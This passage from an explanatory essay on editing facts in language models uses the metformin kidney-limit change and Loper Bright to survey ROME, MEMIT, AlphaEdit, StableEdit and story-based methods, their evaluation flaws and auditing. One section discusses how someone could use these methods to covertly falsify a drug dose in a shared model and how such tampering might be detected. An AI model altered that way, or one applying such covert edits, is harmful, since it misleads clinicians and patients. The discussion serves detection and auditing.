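The first bracket is the gap between the value the layer should return and the value it returns now. *C*, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, summarises the directions in which the layer's keys usually point. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and multiplying a column by a row gives a grid of the same size as *W*, called a rank-one matrix.

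When *k*₁ enters the new layer, the top and bottom of the fraction cancel, so the layer adds the whole gap and returns exactly *v*₁. For any other key *k*, it adds only a share of the gap:

share = (*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*k* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*k*₁)

The share is zero for some keys and larger for keys that resemble *k*₁. The *C*⁻¹ factor makes the change smaller along directions that many keys use, so the edit affects other facts less, though it can still affect them.

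For metformin, an engineer would proceed like this:

1. Write the fact as a subject ("metformin"), a relation ("must not be taken when eGFR is below") and an answer ("30").
2. Find the key. The engineer puts about 50 short random openings in front of "metformin", records what enters the layer at the end of the name each time, and takes the average.
3. Find the value. A program searches for a vector that would make "30" the likely answer if the layer returned it. The search also tries to keep the model's completions of "metformin is a" as they were.
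4. Put both into the formula and replace the weights.

This edit covers only part of what the FDA changed. The old creatinine limit is a separate association, and no new value naturally replaces it. The rules for an eGFR between 30 and 45 and for contrast scans would need their own edits. Meng and colleagues also note that ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction. The edit therefore would not teach the model to answer "metformin" when someone asks which diabetes drug patients must stop below an eGFR of 30.

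The edit could also alter anything else the model has stored about the drug. The key identifies metformin but not the question about kidneys, so the layer may return the new value whenever the name appears. The only safeguard in the search is the phrase "metformin is a".

### Many edits at once

Drug regulators revise many labels, and ROME was not built for long lists. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts together. It looks for the weights with the smallest total error over the old and new pairs, which gives the change

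Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

*K*₁ holds all the new keys side by side, and *R* holds the gap for each key. *C*₀ is a summary of the old keys, multiplied by a factor that sets how strongly the update preserves the old facts. Because the update balances the new facts against the old ones, the layer no longer returns each new value exactly.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, from the third to the eighth in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. It first finds the vector that the eighth layer should produce. It then changes the third layer to close one sixth of the gap between the current vector and this target, the fourth to close one fifth of what remains, and so on until the eighth closes the rest, so each layer contributes about a sixth. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes the same scheme and still uses MEMIT to represent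 this family of editors.

After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J's top prediction was the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time when the question was paraphrased. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME 10,000 times in succession, the top prediction was the new answer only 21.0% of the time, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

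MEMIT's task was made easier by inserting all the facts in one batch, whereas a hospital would have to make corrections month after month. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested repeated editing of GPT-J with MEMIT. GPT-J's scores on neighbouring facts declined steadily, and then the model collapsed, though later than it did with ROME.

### Protecting chosen facts

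Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed confining edits to directions that a set of protected keys does not use. They take the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and construct a grid *P* that turns each of these keys into zero. The editor then adds Δ*P* to the weights instead of Δ. For a protected key *k*₀,

(*W* + Δ*P*)*k*₀ = *Wk*₀ + Δ*Pk*₀ = *Wk*₀

so the layer returns what it did before. A made-up example with keys of only two numbers shows what this costs. For simplicity it leaves out *C* and a term that AlphaEdit uses to keep changes small.

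| Key | Share of the metformin edit it receives, without protection | With drug B protected |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Drug B (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Drug C (0, 1) | 0 | −0.75 |

Protecting drug B forces the edit into another direction, where it disturbs the fact about drug C, which the original edit had not affected. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves far more directions for edits, but the protection still covers only the sampled facts. It is also approximate, because the protected keys extend at least slightly in nearly every direction. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if the keys extend in it by less than a small threshold.

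AlphaEdit still performed much better than MEMIT. After 2,000 edits to a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the edited facts and MEMIT 65.7%. The score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained similar figures and then tested more edits. Performance held up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer models, and heavily edited models also became worse at refusing unsafe requests.

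### How researchers score an edit

Researchers usually report three scores, whose names vary from paper to paper.

| Score | What it measures | Example for the metformin edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, or efficacy | Whether the model gives the new answer to the sentence used in the edit | "Patients must not take metformin when eGFR is below ___" |
| Generalisation | Whether it gives the new answer to a paraphrase | "At what eGFR do patients have to come off metformin?" |
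| Locality, or specificity | Whether other answers stay as they were | The same question about a different drug |

The first two partly test Uptake, and the third partly tests Containment. Some researchers also score fluency, because a damaged model may answer a question about sport with "baseball baseball baseball".

A common benchmark, CounterFact, uses deliberately false edits, such as moving the Space Needle to Paris, so that a model cannot pass by already knowing the answer. It counts an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. This is a low bar, because a third answer can still be more probable than both. A model that gave the new answer "30" a probability of 2%, the old answer "1.5" 1% and "60" 40% would pass, although the doctor would see "60".

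### What happened when edited models wrote freely

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested edited models under conditions closer to real use. They collected 19,249 questions from existing question-answering datasets, kept those that a model got wrong, and edited in the right answers with six methods. Each edit started from a fresh copy of one of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Average reliability was 95.6% on the usual tests, but 38.9% when the models wrote their own replies and another language model marked them.

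Much of the difference came from teacher forcing, in which the testing program supplies the correct words so far and checks only the model's next word. For example, when the right answer is "an eGFR below 30", the program supplies "an eGFR below" and marks "30" as correct, even if the model on its own would have begun with "a creatinine above".

The usual tests also cut off the reply at the length of the right answer. When asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", and a test that stopped after "April 1st" would have marked it correct. For Llama-3 edited with ROME, letting the model finish its reply lowered the score from 95.4% to 47.8%. Giving partial credit for matching words and testing with the exact prompt used for the edit also inflated scores, but by smaller amounts. Just putting an instruction before the question lowered the scores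 of all five methods tested.

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits one after another in each of three models. Reliability averaged 9.3% across all methods except FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, which reached 40.5%. But FT-M damaged other knowledge, and its locality was 20.4% in one model, 7.2% in another and 0.4% in the third. Giving MEMIT all 1,000 facts in one batch raised its score, but not above 30%.

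### Negated and true-or-false questions

A model may also learn to produce the new answer whenever it sees the subject, whatever the rest of the sentence means. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models edited to say that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. The models were then given the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", which they should not complete with "English" if they had learned the new fact.

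The researchers tested nine editors, each after 2,000 edits. On one version of CounterFact, Llama-3 edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 98.2% of the time for the ordinary sentence and 69.4% of the time for the negated one. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 95.6% and 73.1%. The researchers also edited in the statement that a person's language is not English, then asked what it is. With MEMIT, the models answered with the denied language 81.5% of the time.

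Llama-3 was an exception on another dataset, where it completed only 4% to 8% of negated sentences with the new answer, though the edits also succeeded less often there. Negated sentences are an awkward test anyway, because they have many acceptable completions.

The true-or-false test is easier to interpret. Liu and colleagues turned each edited fact into a statement and asked a Qwen2.5 model to judge whether it was true. MEMIT had succeeded on 93.4% of the CounterFact edits by the usual measure, but the model judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. For AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%. All the statements were true according to the edits, so the model mostly rejected facts that it would state when asked directly. This may be partly because the edits were false and contradicted the rest of the model's knowledge. However, Elhelo and colleagues found a similar separation between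 formats in unedited models.

### Damage that the usual scores miss

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 successive edits in five combinations of model and method, then gave each model a general-knowledge test with four options per question, on which guessing scores 25%. Three combinations ended at about that level: AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral (24.3%) and an aggressive setting of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, on Mistral (21.3%). Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and locality looked normal. MEMIT on Qwen2.5 scored 60.5%, compared with 62.8% before editing.

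Anand's AlphaEdit result conflicts with that of Suresh and Hariharan, who tested other models and saw stable performance at 3,000 edits. Anand also estimated the existing keys from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened AlphaEdit's protection of existing knowledge. An engineer therefore can't assume that an editor that works on one model will work on another.

Anand found that even edited models that kept their general knowledge could become worse at answering questions from conflicting documents. In the test, each question about an unedited fact came with three retrieved documents: one correct, one outdated and one misleading. The unedited Qwen2.5 answered 59.2% correctly, and the version edited with MEMIT answered 45.4%. Few real searches return such contradictory documents, but a hospital that both edits its model and gives it documents would have to test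 the two together.

### Results in medicine

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, built a benchmark from two sets of medical examination questions. They edited a model to correct answers it had got wrong, then asked it the original question, a question that applied the same knowledge to a new clinical scenario, and an unrelated question it had previously answered correctly. The table gives the results of single edits to a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion weights, on questions from Indian postgraduate entrance examinations. The unedited model would have scored 0%, 0% and 100% on the three types of question, in that order.

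| Method | Original question | New clinical scenario | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| ROME | 32.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% |
| MEMIT | 28.3% | 25.2% | 64.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% |

These questions have four options, so if an edit disrupted a model's old answers without teaching it the new ones, the model might still get about a quarter right by chance. MEMIT did little better than that. Results varied with the model and the question set, and the study's highest score on the original questions was 66.0%, for LoRA on Qwen2.5.

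Editing in an explanation worked better than editing in only the answer. Chen and colleagues had the model write a rationale from a reference text and used that rationale as the target for the edit. This improved average performance by 6.3% to 11.3%, depending on the model. For metformin, the target might give the risk of lactic acidosis as the reason for the limit.

Repeated medical edits caused further damage. After 50 edits with MEMIT, the same Llama model's score on a general trivia test fell from 51.9% to zero, its score on school mathematics also fell to zero, and its output was largely unreadable. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, the model kept most of its general abilities, but its accuracy on a separate knowledge test dropped by 9.5% in medicine, compared with 3.3% in other subjects. For Qwen2.5, the drop in medicine was 28.3%. A hospital that tested only general ability after editing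 a model could therefore miss damage to its medical knowledge.

### Editors that stay stable

*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a group of recent editing methods that don't collapse over very long sequences of edits. Each edit starts from a gradient, which gives the direction in which a layer's output should move to make the new answer more likely. Gradients for different facts share a component, and if every edit includes it, the model drifts. These methods keep a running average of all the gradients so far, subtract it from each new one and rescale the result. Successive changes then stay moderate in size and interfere very little with one another.

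Ma and colleagues' own version, StableEdit, begins with practice edits to make the running average reliable. After 20,000 edits on one standard dataset, Llama-3 gave the new answer 90.6% of the time, and 88.4% for paraphrases, while MEMIT scored close to zero. After 500,000 edits on a harder dataset, the figures were 72.4% and 66.9%. They continued to two million edits on a third dataset. On five tests of language ability, such as recognising the sentiment of a sentence, the model stayed near its original level up to 30,000 edits.

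This is good evidence that a long sequence of edits need not destroy a model. But efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores do not show whether the edited model avoids the problems that Liu and colleagues found with negated and true-or-false questions, and a test of sentiment would not detect the loss of medical knowledge that Chen and colleagues reported. StableEdit did outperform the closest competing method on a medical editing dataset by the same three scores, but it scored 72.4%, so a pharmacist still could not assume that any particular correction had worked.

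### What remains of the old fact

The results of Elhelo and colleagues suggest that a model holds a fact in several places, yet ROME can change the answer by altering one layer. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this is because ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact but leave it in the model. The altered layer produces such a strong signal that later layers respond mainly to it and the model doesn't give the original answer. In experiments on three models, the researchers recovered most of the original answers without teaching them to the models again.

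In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) recovered about 80% of replaced facts across three models and five editing methods, including AlphaEdit. They did not change the edited weights, so the old facts must still have been available to the edited models.

A correct answer therefore shows an auditor only that the model is now more likely to give the new answer to that question, not that the engineers removed the old one. The difference is crucial when an edit is meant to delete private information. With a drug limit, the concern is that something in ordinary use, such as a patient's 2014 notes citing a creatinine of 1.5, might make the model give the old value again. Neither study measured how often that would happen, which is another reason for the auditor to mention the old limit in some questions.

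Even if old facts persist in a model after an edit, engineers still need a way to undo the edit. Editing has an advantage here because an engineer can save the change to the weights, which is a grid of numbers, and subtract it later. If there was only one edit, this restores the original model. If other edits followed, they started from weights that included the withdrawn edit, so subtracting it leaves a combination that nobody has tested.

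### Detecting edits that nobody authorised

Someone could also use the methods that correct a drug limit to falsify one. A model shared on the internet might contain a changed dose but otherwise behave normally. Checking the file against a trusted hash of the original would show that it had changed. If the hospital has the original weights, it can also subtract one version from the other. A ROME edit would then appear as a rank-one difference in a single layer, though this would not directly show which fact was changed.

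Edits are harder to detect without the original model for comparison. Holmov and colleagues review methods that try to tell edited facts from unedited ones by the patterns they produce inside the model, and others that try to work out an edit's content from the weights. One clue is that the model is too confident in edited facts. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer was about 0.05 for original facts and 0.87 for facts edited with ROME. In a newer Llama model, the probability was also higher for edited facts, but it overlapped much more with the probability for original facts, so this clue alone would identify few edits.

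All these methods require access to the model's weights or internal calculations, which a customer of a remote service does not have. Detecting an edit also does not show whether it was authorized, because a legitimate correction and a malicious one can leave the same trace. Auditors can distinguish them only with a record of approved edits.

### Whether anyone should edit models

Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, argue against editing as a way to keep models accurate, however well a particular method performs. They first object to the premise that a language model is a store of facts. Training rewards plausible text, so if most people wrote that Los Angeles is the capital of California, a model would be likely to repeat it. The same prompt can also produce contradictory answers on different runs. Some questions, such as which government agency faked the moon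 landing, require a model to challenge the premise rather than supply a new fact.

They also object that there are too many facts to edit. Wikidata listed about 107 million items in October 2023, and facts change every day. If engineers edit only the facts they consider important, their choices introduce bias. Edits may also alter obscure facts that nobody thinks to test. Updating everything that follows from a changed fact is computationally hard even in systems built from explicit logical rules.

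Pinter and Elhadad's last concern is that editing encourages users to trust a "corrected" model for facts. They would rather keep facts outside the model, where changing one is like updating a database and the system can cite its source. They acknowledge that a model may still ignore the retrieved document and repeat what it learned in training. They accept editing as a research tool for studying how models work and how robust they are.

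Researchers who work on editing have several replies. Baser and colleagues point out that retraining for each correction is infeasible and that retrieval has its own failures. Yang and colleagues, despite their results, think efficient weight editing is worth pursuing and want better tests to guide it. The objection from scale is also somewhat weaker than it was, because StableEdit takes about a tenth of a second per edit. At that rate, 107 million edits would take roughly four months on one machine, though someone would still have to find out which facts have changed and check that each edit succeeded.

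A hospital could reasonably argue that it needs to correct only the label changes for the drugs it prescribes, not every outdated fact in the model. That list would be short enough to test each change in several wordings and with the old value mentioned. This may justify an urgent edit while the hospital waits for a new version of the model. But a list that short is also easy to keep in a database, where a pharmacist can read and correct each entry without changing the model.

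## Which other answers a correction should change

A pharmacist who learns that the eGFR limit for metformin is now 30 will answer many other questions differently, including some that don't mention metformin. Under the Consequence requirement, a corrected model should do the same. Even when the model retains the edited fact, someone has to decide which other answers should change, and to what.

### What follows from the metformin change

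The table applies the old and new rules to two made-up patients. The old answers use only the creatinine limits (1.5 for men, 1.4 for women).

| Question | Under the old limit | Under the 2016 notice |
|---|---|---|
| May a man of 45 with a creatinine of 1.5 and an eGFR of 55 start metformin? | No | Yes, as far as his kidneys are concerned |
| May a woman of 75 with a creatinine of 1.3 and an eGFR of 40 start it? | Yes | Not recommended |
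| May she continue if her eGFR fell to 40 while she was taking it? | Yes | Her doctor should weigh the benefits and risks |
| How often should her doctor check her eGFR? | The limit did not use eGFR | At least once a year, and more often because of her age |

The FDA meant the change to let more patients take metformin, and the man benefits. In younger people, men and people with more muscle, creatinine tends to make kidneys look worse than they are, as The Medical Letter explains. But the advice for the woman becomes stricter. A model that had learned only that the FDA relaxed the limits would get her case wrong.

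Other consequences depend on facts that the notice does not state. The FDA lists 20 brand names that contain metformin, and 15 of them combine it with another drug. To answer a question about Janumet, the model has to use the fact that Janumet contains metformin. A pharmacist would also check whether the other ingredient has its own kidney-function limit.

Some answers about the drug should stay the same. The answer to "Did the label in 2014 advise against metformin for a man with a creatinine of 1.6?" is yes both before and after the correction. Other answers are a matter of opinion. Doctors generally prescribe metformin first for type 2 diabetes, so a patient with an eGFR of 50 who used to need an alternative might now get metformin. Clinicians should decide whether a model should recommend that, because the notice only permits the drug.

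### A rule that falls while its results stand

*Loper Bright* is a harder case, because many answers that seem to depend on *Chevron*, which it overruled, should stay the same. Under *Chevron*, courts deferred to an agency only after finding the statute ambiguous, so some decisions from that period never relied on deference.

| Question | Before *Loper Bright* | After |
|---|---|---|
| Must a judge accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute? | Yes | No |
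| Does a decision that found a statute unambiguous still count as precedent? | Yes | Yes |
| Does *Chevron*'s own holding on the Clean Air Act? | Yes | Yes |
| If a court once upheld an agency's reading and the agency now adopts another reasonable one, must judges accept it? | Yes | Courts have disagreed |

The last row matters to anyone whose case depends on the new reading. The U.S. Supreme Court protected earlier holdings about "specific agency actions", and Nash (2025) asks what that protection means in practice. Harvard Law Review's *How Much of the Regulatory State is Safe Post–Loper Bright?* compares two answers from federal courts of appeals, each of which covers a region called a circuit.

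A 2009 Ninth Circuit decision accepted the immigration board's view that theft involves "moral turpitude" only if the thief means to deprive the owner permanently. The board widened its definition in 2016. In *Lopez v. Garland* (2024), the court examined the wider definition afresh and upheld it as the better reading. Under another reading of the Supreme Court's instruction, the 2009 definition would have bound the court, and some thefts would not have counted as involving moral turpitude.

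In 1991 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that barred family-planning clinics with federal funding from giving abortion counselling. The Sixth Circuit later relied partly on that decision when it declined to block a rule that required clinics to offer such counselling, giving the agency more freedom. A dissenting judge objected that the 1991 decision had upheld a different rule. According to *Yanez Piedra and Statutory Stare Decisis After Loper Bright* (2026), a commentary from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the Supreme Court later vacated the Sixth Circuit's ruling at the parties' request, without settling the matter.

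In August 2026 the Fourth Circuit set out three possible readings in a footnote to an immigration case, reproduced in Law.co's *Lizbeyde Piedra v. Todd Blanche* (2026):

- A court that once accepted an agency's interpretation must keep applying it.
- The old decision binds only for the particular agency action it upheld.
- Courts should weigh the factors that the Supreme Court uses when it considers overruling a precedent.

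The Fourth Circuit did not choose between them, and the choice affects many answers. Harvard Law Review's essay estimates that about fifty Supreme Court decisions upheld agencies under *Chevron*, and cites a study that found a little over 750 such decisions by courts of appeals between 2003 and 2013. The answers also depend on the circuit, because one circuit's old decision does not bind the others (Congressional Research Service, 2024). No program could work out these answers from the sentence "*Chevron* is overruled", because they depend on the rest of the opinion, on later cases and on how lawyers read them.

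### Why logic leaves a choice

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied the general problem since the 1980s under the name of belief revision. Its standard theory is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Two of them had worked on changes in legal codes before that. The theory describes a reasoner by the set of sentences they accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives six basic postulates for adding a new sentence, which in plain words are:

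- **Closure:** the revised set contains everything that follows from it.
- **Success:** it contains the new sentence.
- **Inclusion:** it contains nothing that does not follow from the old beliefs and the new sentence together.
- **Vacuity:** if the new sentence contradicts nothing, the reasoner gives nothing up.
- **Consistency:** the revised set has no contradictions, unless the new sentence contradicts itself.
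- **Extensionality:** two logically equivalent sentences lead to the same result.

These rules say a good deal about what a revision must look like, but not which beliefs to give up. Suppose that a lawyer held three beliefs before *Loper Bright*:

1. If the Supreme Court overrules *Chevron*, decisions that relied on it no longer bind.
2. The Clean Air Act holding relied on *Chevron*.
3. The Clean Air Act holding binds.

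The lawyer now learns that the Court has overruled *Chevron*. The three beliefs can't all be true given this news, but dropping any one of them removes the contradiction. The postulates allow the lawyer to drop any one, or more than one. The lawyer would know from the Supreme Court's opinion to drop the first, but a model that received only the headline might drop the third.

AGM uses a selection function to pick the best of the possible results. One way to build this function is to rank beliefs by how much the reasoner would lose by giving them up, which Gärdenfors called epistemic entrenchment. Laws of nature would usually outrank single facts because they explain more. A programmer who applied the same preference to law would keep the general principle in the first belief and drop the particular holding, which is the opposite of what the Court did. The theory works once someone supplies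 the ranking, but doing so in medicine and law takes professional knowledge.

Bayesian theories replace acceptance with degrees of confidence, called credences. When new evidence rules out some possibilities, the reasoner sets their credences to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add to 100%. Suppose that before the ruling a lawyer gave 80% to "*Chevron* survives", 15% to "it falls and the old holdings stand" and 5% to "it falls and the old holdings fall too". After learning only that *Chevron* has fallen, the lawyer should give 75% and 25% to the last two. A colleague who had given those two 5% and 15% should now give them 25% and 75%.

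Both lawyers have followed the rule perfectly. They reached different conclusions because they started from different credences, called priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a long dispute over whether anything beyond internal coherence makes one prior better than another. The Bayesian method does improve on AGM in one respect, because an auditor who knows the priors has exactly one right revision to compare the model with.

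### Twelve problems for anyone who edits a model

Hase and colleagues (2024) apply this philosophy to language models in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. Unlike Pinter and Elhadad, they consider editing necessary, but they argue that researchers have not said clearly what a correct edit would do. They list twelve open problems in three groups.

Defining the task raises five problems. The conclusions a model should draw from a new fact depend on its background beliefs, which researchers rarely check. A fact may also be compatible with many possible worlds: if Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American or both Canadian. Extreme edits, such as the claim that the moon is made of cheese, would test whether a model accepts any correction, but nobody can list their consequences. Edits usually arrive without a source or context, so a model can't distinguish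 a regulator's correction from a prank. Working out consequences also takes computing time, so a system has to stop at some point.

Three more problems concern the tests. Experts may disagree about how strongly one fact supports another, such as how likely a newly discovered vertebrate is to be venomous. Some benchmark statements are too vague to mark true or false, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck". Most benchmarks also test whether falsehoods can be inserted into a model, which earlier work found easier than correcting its mistakes. Testing real corrections requires questions that the model gets wrong, and these are hard to write for a capable model.

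The last four question whether a model has beliefs to edit:

- A model may imitate many different authors instead of holding one set of beliefs, in which case it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes.
- It may be more like a database, whose consistency is the responsibility of the people who fill it.
- Training on fixed text may never have taught it how to revise a belief, so a few more training steps on one sentence need not produce a sensible revision.
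- It can express 80% confidence through the probability it gives to an answer or by writing "I am 80% sure", and an edit may change one without the other.

An auditor can set some of these problems aside. Whether a model "really" believes the metformin limit matters little to a patient if the model's answers are right. The auditor still has to deal with context and expert disagreement, because both affect which answer to record as correct.

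### A test with exact answers

To measure revision without relying on experts' opinions, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and set up dependencies between their properties, so that, for example, where someone studied affected their likely occupation. They generated a training text containing 100,000 true facts, with some noise, and trained a model of 83 million weights on it from scratch. By counting sentences in the same text, they could calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe. For an occupation, the calculation is

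P(architect) = sum over all schools of P(person attended the school) × P(architect, given that school)

Suppose, using made-up figures, that 60% of people who attended school A and 5% of those who attended school B are architects. If the reasoner is 90% sure that a person attended A and 10% sure of B, the probability that the person is an architect is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 55%. An edit that raises the probability of B to 95% should lower the probability that the person is an architect to 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 8%. The reasoner treats an edit as a new observation with a stated weight, so weak evidence changes its beliefs less than strong evidence does.

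The researchers then used LoRA fine-tuning to edit the language model on 5,000 test cases. The edited model gave the new fact every time. In cases where the edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model answered that question correctly 97% of the time before the edit but only 1% afterwards, because the correct answer had changed and the model had not updated its own. Its answers about other people hardly changed, so the edits would have scored almost perfectly on an ordinary test of success and locality.

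Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their model was tiny and had not learned what words such as "and" and "not" mean. A larger model might do better. They also tested only one editing method. The experiment is more useful for measuring errors than for judging current models, because it shows exactly how far each answer is from what it should be. Nobody has a comparable formula for calculating how other answers should change after *Loper Bright*.

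### From single facts to chains

Two earlier benchmarks, MQuAKE (2023) and RippleEdits (2024), test simpler consequences, which follow from an edit with certainty. MQuAKE uses multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine several facts. For example, a model that has learned that Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister should be able to name the prime minister's wife. A similar question about metformin would be "May a patient with an eGFR of 27 take Janumet?", which requires the model to combine the new limit with the ingredients of Janumet.

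Older editing methods do badly on multi-hop questions even in a fairly recent model. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaEdit and ROME on Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, using a version of MQuAKE with deliberately false edits. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model reproduced 97.6% of the new facts but answered only 17.6% of the multi-hop questions correctly. With ROME, the figures were 78.0% and 11.7%.

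### Teaching a fact with its story

Gao and colleagues suspect that models fail to use new facts because editors present them as bare statements. Their own method gives the model a reason to connect the fact with what it already knows:

1. Another model, Gemini 3, writes a short background story about the change, similar to a news report. For a new head of McDonald's, the story might explain the appointment.
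2. The model that is to be updated suggests related facts it already knows, such as the company's slogan. It then writes questions that need both, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?"
3. A copy of the model, called the teacher, answers the questions with the story in front of it.
4. Training adjusts a second copy, the student, to give the same probabilities as the teacher, usually without seeing the story. The student therefore has to store the new fact in its weights.

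The researchers tested this on false edits from MQuAKE and on FictBio, a set of more realistic updates, such as invented people becoming company heads or government officials. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B when it reasoned step by step before answering.

| Method | FictBio: states the new fact | FictBio: multi-hop questions | FictBio: questions needing two or three new facts | MQuAKE: multi-hop questions |
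|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 5.3% | 0.9% | 19.8% | 7.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 17.5% | 3.6% | 20.8% | 14.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.5% | 83.5% | 37.5% | 27.1% |
| Stories with direct questions | 98.2% | 92.0% | 84.4% | 41.8% |
| Stories with multi-hop questions, trained on answers | 98.2% | 94.4% | 99.0% | 43.6% |
| Stories with multi-hop questions, trained on reasoning too | 100% | 89.8% | 58.3% | 83.0% |

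The older editors showed a weakness when the edited models reasoned. Without reasoning, the model edited with AlphaEdit stated 96.5% of the new FictBio facts. On questions about one realistic change, stories with direct questions did nearly as well as stories with multi-hop questions, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the method. The multi-hop questions helped more when several changes had to be combined, such as for a patient affected by two revised drug labels.

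The best form of training depended on how plausible the change was. Training on answers alone worked best for FictBio. On false edits such as "The official language of Japan is Swedish", a model trained that way often rejected the new fact while reasoning, and training on the teacher's reasoning helped it keep the fact. When the researchers replaced the stories with bare facts, the teacher's reasoning became sceptical and sometimes treated the fact as something the user wanted it to pretend was true. Real corrections are more like FictBio, and they usually come with text that can serve as the story. The FDA's notice explains why the agency replaced creatinine with eGFR, and the opinion in *Loper Bright* contains the passage that protects old holdings.

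These results are much better than any editor achieved a few years ago, but each question has one right answer at the end of a short chain. Gao and colleagues also report that the updated model sometimes applied new knowledge where it did not belong, and that conflicting updates over time remain difficult. For example, a model that overapplied the metformin change might use the eGFR limit when asked about the 2014 label.

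The method also depends on the model to identify what the change affects. If the model hasn't learned that Janumet contains metformin, it won't generate a training question about Janumet. And if the teacher wrongly treats every decision under *Chevron* as having lost its force, the student will learn that mistake as part of the correction.

### Doctors and judges are inconsistent too

It may seem unfair to demand this of a model when professionals don't manage it. The FDA's notice cites a 1999 paper titled "Contra-indications to metformin therapy are largely disregarded". Courts of appeals have read the same paragraph of *Loper Bright* differently, and Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Eleventh Circuit Immigration Decision Joins Debate Over Stare Decisis After Loper Bright* describes two judges who disagreed about it in one case.

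The objection rules out perfect coherence as a standard. People stop thinking through the consequences of a new fact when the effort no longer seems worthwhile, and Hase and colleagues note that this can be rational. But much of the disagreement in these examples differs from the inconsistency found in edited models. Some doctors who prescribed metformin against the old label were probably exercising judgment, and the studies the FDA later reviewed supported wider use. Judges publish their reasons, so a lawyer can find out which reading applies in which circuit and challenge it on appeal. A model that gives the limit as 30 and then approves the drug for a patient at 27 is contradicting its own answer, which is different from interpreting the evidence another way.

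Professionals also make careless mistakes, and a model that made fewer could still be worth using. But the comparison would have to use the same questions for both and account for the fact that a gap in one model version recurs in every hospital that uses it, whereas a gap in one doctor's knowledge affects only that doctor's patients.

### A list written before the update

An auditor can demand a list of questions that depend on a correction, with their expected answers, but not every consequence of the correction. Each entry should cite a source for the answer and give its date. For metformin, the list would cover starting, continuing and monitoring treatment, contrast scans, and drugs that combine metformin with others, with patients on both sides of each limit. For *Loper Bright*, it would include old holdings that survive and name the circuit where that matters. Where courts disagree,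 the expected answer should be that the question is unsettled, followed by the main positions.

Someone other than the developer should write the list of questions, and finish it before the developer updates the model. Otherwise the developer could train on the questions or leave out the ones the model fails. Using the model to suggest questions takes little work and may add some that people miss, but its suggestions will have the same gaps as its knowledge. A pharmacist or lawyer who works with the rule should therefore decide which questions to include.

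Two specialists working separately can also estimate how much they have missed. Suppose one pharmacist lists 40 dependent questions and another lists 30, with 20 in common. The second pharmacist found half of the first one's questions. If the second pharmacist also found half of all the dependent questions, there are 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so ten are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both pharmacists are likely to think of the obvious questions and overlook the same obscure ones.

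## Certifying that an update left everything else alone

A pharmacist can list the answers that should change when the limit for metformin changes. The Containment requirement covers all the other answers, including those about every other drug and, on a general-purpose system, those about contracts and football. Nobody can list all of these, so an auditor can only sample them.

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, show how to turn such a sample into a guarantee. The developer declares in advance which questions an update should affect, and the auditor certifies that the update changed at most a stated share of the answers to all other questions. They tested models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, none of them a leading commercial system, mostly on multiple-choice questions.

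### Declaring the scope before training

The method compares the incumbent, the model now in service, with the candidate, the updated version proposed to replace it. Applied to the metformin correction, it has five steps:

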